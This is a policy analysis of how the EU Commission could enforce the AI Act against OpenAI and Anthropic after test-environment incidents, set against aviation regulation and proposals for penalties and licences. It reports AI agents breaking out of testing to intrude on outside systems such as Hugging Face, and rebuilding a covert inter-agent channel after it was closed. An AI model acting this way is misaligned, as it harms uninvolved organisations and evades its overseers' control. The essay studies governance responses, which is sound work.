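Reports differ on when OpenAI and Anthropic received formal requests. In August, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said that the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), published on 9 October, was the earliest report to name the two companies as recipients. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that the news came from an interview with Virkkunen, who said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests.

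*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Bloomberg dates those requests to October. The Commission therefore most likely spared the two companies in August, found their voluntary answers inadequate and sent the requests between 1 and 9 October.

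The Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions became public in November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which describes them as a request for additional information. They closely match Bloomberg's description of the October requests, so they may be the same requests reported late rather than another round.

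On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). That was still the position on 6 December.

### The exemption for research and testing

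Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service", as quoted by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Whether the Commission can punish the two companies depends largely on the scope of this exemption.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. The duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models on the market, but OpenAI was evaluating this model internally and had not released it. Küsters regards the gap as structural, since developers run their most demanding tests before release.

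The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but this may not help the Commission much. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. The companies can reply that they planned no such trial and that an accident does not turn a laboratory test into one.

Another route for the Commission is to treat internal use of a model as placing it on the market. It told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that such use might qualify and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not provide enough legal certainty.

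Pistillo (2025) makes this argument in more detail in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU, so the exemption could end when staff begin to use a model for ordinary work. This can happen long before release. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

However, Pistillo also concludes that testing before internal deployment is arguably still exempt. The Commission would therefore have to show that the company was already using the model for more than tests. It would also have to show a link to the EU. Another difficulty is that the definition covers AI systems, not models.

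#### A failed risk assessment

Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument doesn't require the Commission to treat the test itself as illegal. Under the Code of Practice, the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks covers a model's entire life, including development before release. Pistillo warns against confusing this duty with the question of whether the Act covers internal deployment.

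On this view, the incidents are evidence about a company's safety practices. If a provider cannot keep a model inside a test environment, its assessment of loss-of-control risk is probably deficient, and the same people and methods may have produced the assessments of its released models. The Commission may examine those assessments regardless of the test's status.

This argument is stronger for some models than others. OpenAI began supplying GPT-5.6 to approved customers in June. If any of them were in the EU, GPT-5.6 Sol was probably on the EU market before the Hugging Face breach, and the exemption would no longer cover its testing. For the unreleased model, OpenAI has a good defence unless it later released the model in the EU. If it did, an assessment made for that release would have to address what happened during testing.

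*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI's decision to report it does not settle whether it had to. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a cautious company may report an incident even if it believes it has no duty to.

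Another difficulty is that the Hugging Face breach happened before the Commission could impose fines. The companies can argue that EU law does not allow a penalty for conduct that ended before the penalty existed. A risk assessment that remained inadequate after 2 August would be a continuing breach, so the Commission would be safer basing its case on the companies' practices since that date.

The exemption is a good defence of the test of the unreleased model, but not of the risk assessments for models already on sale, where it is weak. The Commission should therefore focus on the released models and use the incidents as evidence.

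### The incidents under aviation rules

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic held certificates like an aviation organisation's, and their approved manuals required them to keep models away from outside systems during testing. Suppose also that the authority learned of each incident when it became public.

An inspector would probably grade the Hugging Face breach as level 1, because OpenAI had broken its own manual and the breach had already harmed an uninvolved organisation. OpenAI could argue for level 2 because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. But its monitoring also failed. According to Küsters' account of a talk by OpenAI staff, the agents' unauthorised activity was discovered only about two months later, through an unrelated outage.

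Anthropic's incidents would probably also be level 1, since several intrusions with a similar cause suggest a systemic failure. The use of the Graz wiki looks more like level 2. The RubyGems case is harder to grade because OpenAI disputes part of the researchers' account, but a failure to report it could be a separate level 2 finding.

#### Immediate action

The authority would have to act at once. It could prohibit tests of offensive cyber capabilities, or allow them only on computers with no physical connection to the internet. Both companies could keep their chatbots running and continue other research.

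#### The corrective action plan

Each company would then have to explain the root cause. Anthropic's misconfiguration explains how its models reached the internet, but an inspector would also ask why nobody checked the connection before the tests began.

OpenAI would have more to explain. It had found an unauthorised channel through which its agents shared information, reset it, and closed the weaknesses behind it, but a model that was still running rebuilt the channel within two days. An inspector would reject a plan that again fixed only the known weaknesses, because that had already failed.

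Arnold and Llerena ask how well OpenAI had secured the test environment, how long it took to detect and stop the breach, whether it should have seen the risk from earlier incidents, and what safeguards it would add before resuming tests. These questions would make a good outline for the plan.

#### The deadline and the condition for release

Under a level 1 restriction, the company would lose testing time with every day of delay. If the inspector had instead graded the Hugging Face breach as level 2 on 21 July, OpenAI would have had until 21 October at the latest to correct it or obtain an extension.

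Before lifting the restriction, the authority would want evidence that the correction worked. It might ask independent specialists to try to get a model out of the new test environment, and require the company to show that its monitoring raised an alarm when they tried. A description of the new safeguards would not be enough. EASA likewise wanted verifiable evidence before Pakistan International Airlines could return.

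### The same facts under the AI Act

The table counts days from 2 August, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Confidential steps may be missing.

| Step | Power available | Use by 6 December 2026 | Days after 2 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting information | Article 91 | General requests on 24 August; requests to both companies by 9 October | 22; 68 at most |
| Structured dialogue | The AI Office may invite the provider | Informal contact, but no formal dialogue announced | – |
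| Evaluating a model | Article 92 | None announced | – |
| Interim measure | Implementing regulation, Article 5(3) | None announced | – |
| Binding commitments | Article 93(3) | None announced | – |
| Mitigation request | Article 93(1)(b), after an evaluation | None announced | – |
| Market measure | Article 93(1)(c) | A spokesperson mentioned recall on 11 September, but the Commission announced no request | 40 |
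| Formal proceedings | Implementing regulation | Not opened | 126 and counting |
| Fine | Article 101 | None | – |

The Commission has therefore used one of its powers in four months, though it has gathered technical information in other ways. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but nobody has described this work as an Article 92 evaluation. On 9 October, the Commission's scientific panel on AI held a special meeting on loss of control and on how well developers can monitor their models.

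An aviation authority would have had to restrict the tests on the day it made its level 1 finding. The Commission's delay is partly understandable, because it had no enforcement powers when OpenAI made its disclosure and is using them for the first time. It also has few specialists. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in June.

According to Euractiv, the Commission also sends a second request to a company that ignores the first, and the company risks a fine for not responding only after that. Article 101 does not require the second request. The practice resembles EU competition law, under which a company may decline to answer a "simple request" but may not mislead the Commission.

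A fine will not come soon. If the Commission opened proceedings and sent its preliminary findings on 15 December, the companies would have until at least 5 January to reply, 156 days after the powers began. The Commission would normally need much longer to prepare such findings.

Opening proceedings would also probably end the Commission's power to order an interim measure. If it has evidence that another dangerous test is imminent, it should decide on an interim measure before it opens the case.

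### Where the aviation comparison fails

A new aircraft type normally makes its test flights under a permit to fly, which applies to aircraft that have not yet met the requirements for an ordinary certificate. Its approved conditions can cover the crew, the airspace and the people on board. Experienced manufacturers may issue some of these permits themselves, but only under an approval that the authority can limit or withdraw.

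A developer needs no permit to test an AI model, although the example above assumes a certificate and an approved manual. Nobody had approved the conditions of the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, so an official cannot simply compare what happened with what the company had permission to do. The Commission also has no permit to withhold while the company improves its test environment.

The Commission's market measures control the supply of a model in the EU, but these incidents began inside the companies' own testing. Even if OpenAI had withdrawn every released model from Europe in June, its agents could still have broken into Hugging Face in July. Lagodinsky similarly told MLex that the risk arises once the technology is available, not when the public receives it.

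Aviation also has better ways of finding out what went wrong. Küsters points out that independent accident investigators examine test flights as well as certified operations. Almost everything the public knows about the Hugging Face breach comes from the two companies involved.

### Which threats the companies would believe

A recall is the least credible threat in these cases. It would disrupt thousands of European customers and probably provoke the US government, but it would not stop either company from testing its next model. Article 93(1)(c) allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model, so Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, overstated the problem when he told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models in the European market at all. But he is right that the final penalty for refusing such a request is a fine.

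A fine for a false or incomplete answer is much more plausible. The Commission would not have to win the argument about testing, because both companies sell models in the EU and must answer questions about their compliance. It could check their answers against each other, outside researchers' findings and the companies' own publications.

Formal proceedings over the risk assessments for released models are also plausible, and Bloomberg's report suggests that the Commission is preparing such proceedings. They would be most useful for obtaining binding commitments. A company could promise to have independent specialists check its test environment before any high-risk cyber test, to report every unauthorised connection within a fixed number of days, and to complete the work by a stated date. This would come close to an aviation condition for release without anyone losing access to a model.

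The companies have reasons to agree to a binding commitment, since it could end the case without a fine and some of the work has already begun. In September, OpenAI announced an internal framework to speed up reporting of unexpected behaviour by its models. OpenAI would give up little by promising the Commission something it already intends to do, so the Commission should ask for more.

This approach faces serious objections. If the companies' lawyers expect a court to read the exemption broadly, the companies may offer no commitments and wait. The Commission would then have to risk its first case on a disputed provision, and a defeat could put most internal testing beyond its reach. It would also remain unclear whether the Commission could fine a company for breaking a commitment.

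A fine could also discourage disclosure. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, so a heavy fine on either might lead other providers to report less. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information already attract more scrutiny than those that don't. The Commission could reduce this effect by lowering fines when providers disclose incidents promptly and raising them when providers fail to report.

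Uuk describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called on the Commission to use its full range of enforcement powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They have a point about the recall threat, because each time the Commission mentions it without acting, providers have more reason to ignore it. The threat would become believable if an evaluation showed that a released model could break into outside systems on its own while customers were using it. The Commission has been able to run that evaluation since 2 August.

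## Giving the regulator a permission it can withdraw

If OpenAI and Anthropic had needed permission to test or sell their models, the Commission could have withheld it until they corrected their mistakes. The AI Act requires no such permission. The table lists several ways to create something similar, from the smallest legal change to the largest.

| Option | What the regulator could withdraw | EU law needed |
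|---|---|---|
| Guidance that grades breaches | Informal treatment of a case | None |
| Commitments with a built-in consequence | One function of a model | None |
| Conditions in public contracts | Access to public buyers | None for single tenders; legislation for an EU-wide rule |
| Periodic penalty payments | Nothing, but delay becomes expensive | An amendment to Article 101 |
| Audits whose approval can lapse | The right to release new models | New duties for providers and rules for auditors |
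| Approval before release | The right to sell a model | A licensing system |
| Approval before training | The right to start or continue training | A licensing system in the country where training takes place |

### Guidance that grades breaches

The Commission could publish guidelines that sort breaches into two levels. The serious level might cover refusing access, giving false information and releasing a model without any assessment of systemic risk. The Commission would promise to open formal proceedings on serious breaches within ten working days. Providers, like airlines, would have three months to correct other breaches, and any breach not corrected by then would become serious.

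Some of the vocabulary already exists. The Code of Practice and the Commission's guidelines both use the term "serious cybersecurity breach", and Herbosch and Bastians note that the guidelines apply it to breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure. The term helps a provider decide whether to report an incident, but not predict how the Commission will respond.

EU case law makes it hard for the Commission to ignore a promise made in its guidelines, even though guidelines are not legislation. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules of this kind, and that departing from them may breach the principle of equal treatment. If the Commission let one provider off, the next one could argue unequal treatment in its appeal.

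### Commitments with a built-in consequence

The Commission can already make a provider's commitments binding. It could accept only offers that include dated steps and a consequence that the provider promises to carry out.

Suppose a provider's model can operate other computers. The provider could commit to having its safeguards independently tested by 31 March 2027 and fixing any weaknesses by 30 June. If it missed either date, it would switch off computer use for EU customers on 1 July. Permission for that one function would then lapse without a new Commission decision.

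The provider has to agree, and it may refuse. But a provider that expects to meet the dates gives up little by agreeing, so a refusal suggests some doubt about its own timetable. A provider that agrees might still break its promise, and it is unclear whether the Commission could fine it for that alone. The Commission could reduce this risk by securing its evidence of the original infringement before accepting the offer, so that it could quickly return to that case.

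### Public contracts

EU procurement law lets public buyers exclude a company for grave professional misconduct or serious failures in an earlier public contract. The company can become eligible again by showing that it has cooperated with investigators and taken steps to prevent a repeat, much like an airline with a corrective action plan.

A ministry that buys an AI assistant could therefore require that the provider of the underlying model have no serious breach that is overdue for correction. The US government already uses its purchasing power to influence models. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) mentions a presidential directive that federal agencies buy only "ideologically neutral" models.

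In many tenders, the bidder is a software company that builds on somebody else's model, but the buyer can attach the condition to the model, whoever sells it. The size of the market is a bigger limitation. A provider that earns 2% of its revenue from European governments can lose only that 2%, unless private customers adopt the same condition. Public buyers would also have to apply the condition equally to European and foreign models, because international trade rules protect many foreign bidders.

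### Daily penalties and the American amounts

The EU could amend Article 101 to let the Commission impose periodic penalty payments on model providers, with the same cap of 5% of average daily turnover that applies to AI products. Amending the Act need not take years, since the July 2026 amendments became law about eight months after the Commission proposed them in November 2025.

American laws and bills mostly use fixed sums for penalties. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

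Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. It would create an AI Safety Board in the US Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable standards. According to Mills, the maximum penalty would be $250,000 per violation per day. Grube (2026) reports in *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* that developers would also have to share new models with the government before releasing them, and that the sponsors tried to force a Senate vote on the bill.

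Two other Senate bills set minimum daily fines:

- A bill that Warner introduced in July 2026 would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before release. The fine would be at least $100,000 for each day that a non-compliant model remains available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*.
- A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department test the most advanced systems. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* puts its fine at no less than $1 million a day.

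The next table applies these amounts to a single 90-day breach by a company with annual revenue of $13 billion, roughly what the press reported for OpenAI in 2025. It assumes that New York would count the breach as one violation.

| Law or proposal | Penalty for 90 days | Equivalent revenue |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation | Up to $1 million | 40 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violation | Up to $3 million | 2 hours |
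| Warner bill, July 2026 | At least $9 million | 6 hours |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Up to $22.5 million | 15 hours |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | At least $90 million | 2.5 days |
| 5% of daily turnover, if the EU extended it to models | Up to $160 million | 4.5 days |
| Fine under Article 101 | Up to $390 million | 11 days |

On the fifth day of a violation, the Schatz–Warner penalty would overtake New York's maximum for a first violation. But a single violation would have to continue for more than four years before the total reached the ceiling in Article 101. The model released too soon in the earlier example earned about €1.6 million a day. If a euro equals a dollar, the provider would have to commit seven violations at once before the daily penalty exceeded those earnings.

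Fixed sums also burden small developers more than large ones. $250,000 is nearly two days' revenue for a developer with annual revenue of $50 million, but ten minutes' revenue for the company in the table. Setting the sum as a percentage of turnover avoids this.

Under any of these rules, a rich company can decide to pay and carry on. Warner's July bill addresses this most directly, because the payments stop when the company takes the model off the market. A high enough daily payment would work much like a suspension.

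### An audit approval that can lapse

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Illinois is the first US state to require this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Your AI Reference (2026). The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

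An audit works as a permission only if failing it stops the provider from doing something. The EU could amend the AI Act so that a provider may release a new model with systemic risk only while it holds an approval from an authorised auditor. If the approval expired, the provider could keep selling its existing models but could not release another model with systemic risk until it passed a new audit.

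If the Commission did nothing, the approval would lapse and the next model would stay off the market. In this respect the approval would be stricter than an air operator certificate, which does not expire.

Auditors depend on fees from the companies they judge, so a developer could shop around for a lenient one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests that the government could authorise and inspect private evaluators. It could then withdraw an auditor's authorisation as well as a developer's approval. It would help more to assign the auditor instead of letting the developer choose.

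Financial auditing shows that a permission can be hard to withdraw when few firms hold it. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, stopped auditing public companies in 2002 after a criminal conviction connected with the collapse of Enron. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but too late to save the firm. Only four large firms remained, so regulators had good reason to hesitate before removing another. Few organisations can test a frontier AI model today, so a regulator of AI auditors would have this problem from the beginning.

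### Approval before release or training

In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw the licences. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a licensing system later that year. More recently, Semafor reported that Representative Ro Khanna had called for new models to be certified and for a new federal agency.

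In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a plan based on the US Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test each large model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) extended the plan to what companies do before release. They would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or using one internally. The government could block training and internal use as well as sales, through a "well-defined administrative process" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to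 help build its successors. Amodei opposes a general pause.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter, experimental wait of 14 days. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Like Boeing's production cap, a waiting period slows a company's next step without affecting its current sales. But outsiders cannot see how a company uses a model internally, so the rule would be hard to enforce without the evaluators that Amodei wants to place inside each company.

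A power to block is still weaker than a licence, because a model can be released if an overworked agency fails to object. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing system, a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. An overworked agency would then delay releases, which would give developers a strong reason to answer its questions quickly.

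Hashim and colleagues nevertheless consider the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest of the bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, set binding safety standards and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Any of these bills may also fail. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told Newsweek that the Trump administration would veto whatever Congress enacted.

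#### What the EU could license

The EU could require approval before a company sells a model in Europe, but it could hardly license a training run in the United States. Approval before training would therefore depend mostly on American law.

Europe's treatment of foreign airlines offers a way around this. Their home authorities oversee them, but they also need a separate authorisation from EASA. The Commission could similarly accept an American approval of a model, carry out spot checks, and withdraw EU permission if the American oversight proved poor. This would be politically difficult, because the Commission would sometimes have to say publicly that it did not trust the US government's judgement.

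#### Stopping a model without a licence

A government can stop a model without a licensing system. The US Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 with a single letter. A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

Five Democratic senators criticised the June order in a letter as part of an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They warned that customers who cannot rely on American models may turn to Chinese ones. They also asked whether affected companies would receive notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, a timetable for the decision and a way to appeal. An airline facing suspension in Europe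 has most of these protections, and a licensing law could also give them to AI companies that hold a licence.

### Who gains from a licence

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge is that an established company is shaping the rules for its own benefit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn this accusation before. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside the company.

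Anthropic has a motive to favor an approval process, since it can afford one more easily than a new competitor can. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that the company's earlier legislative proposal applies only when at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage are at stake. In practice, the Commerce Department would be the only agency able to stop a model.

However, groups with no AI models to sell want stricter rules than that. A letter from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also signed by Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asks the Senate to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. Amodei wants states to stay free to go further than federal law in most areas, which would expose Anthropic to more regulation. Suspicion of regulatory capture is best directed at details such as who writes the tests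 and whether the agency ever refuses an established company.

Many of the American proposals apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, but Lawfare notes that start-ups say they would still bear the burden of compliance. For example, large customers may demand the same paperwork from every supplier.

Waiting also costs a small company more relative to its size. A start-up that spends €2 million a month and waits three months for approval spends €6 million before it can sell anything. A provider with an annual turnover of €5 billion takes in that much in less than half a day. A legal deadline for the regulator would do little for the start-up unless it could release its model once the deadline passed, and in that case the licence would give the regulator only a power to block releases.

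Exempting small companies also carries a risk, because a developer with little revenue can still train a dangerous model. This is why the AI Act bases its main test on computing power.

### What a licence cannot reach

Once a model's weights are public, withdrawing a licence has the same limits as a recall. A licensing law could forbid cloud companies to host unlicensed models, much as airports can turn away unauthorised aircraft, but it could not stop people from running private copies. A developer outside the EU could also publish its weights without applying for a licence. For open-weight models, the regulator effectively gets one decision, before publication, so it should demand stronger evidence than it would for a hosted model that the provider can switch off.

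The regulator must also be able to judge what it receives. Amodei concedes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that regulators often lack the information they need. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes an OpenAI policy blueprint for listing obligations without stating the prerequisites they depend on. For instance, an agency cannot require an evaluation of severe risks until someone has developed a reliable one.

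An agency with too few experts might approve models on the developers' word, which would give customers false reassurance. It might also delay every application until the industry persuaded politicians to weaken the agency. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes calls for the capacity to verify providers' claims about computing power and test results. The Commission needs that capacity even without a licensing system. Licence fees could help pay for it, just as EASA charges companies for certification work.

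### Testing the idea against aviation

Aviation shows that licensing alone does not make enforcement credible. Pakistan's aviation authority could suspend any pilot or airline in the country, yet EASA lost confidence in its oversight. The FAA, with far more staff, also let an airline keep flying non-compliant aircraft.

Authorities' threats have been more credible when they had inspectors, deadlines and a measure short of closing the company. TAAG Angola Airlines, for example, produced an acceptable plan after EASA set a deadline and threatened to suspend the airline. An AI licence without such arrangements would leave the regulator with one drastic threat, which large providers would not expect it to carry out.

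The same point applies to the earlier calculation, in which withdrawing a widely used model did €950 million more harm than good. A licence would clearly give the Commission the legal power to withdraw the model, and might cut the Commission's cost from €50 million to €20 million. Revoking the licence would still do €920 million more harm than good, because customers would depend on the model as much as before.

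Refusing permission for the provider's next model is different, because nobody depends on it yet. Suppose a refusal would prevent €300 million of harm but cost waiting customers €50 million, the Commission €20 million and the EU €150 million in a dispute with Washington. The Commission would come out €80 million ahead, so the provider would have to take the threat seriously. A licensing system should therefore concentrate on new models and training runs, and deal with most problems in existing models by restricting particular functions. EASA does something similar when it lets a foreign airline keep flying but forbids it to add aircraft or routes.
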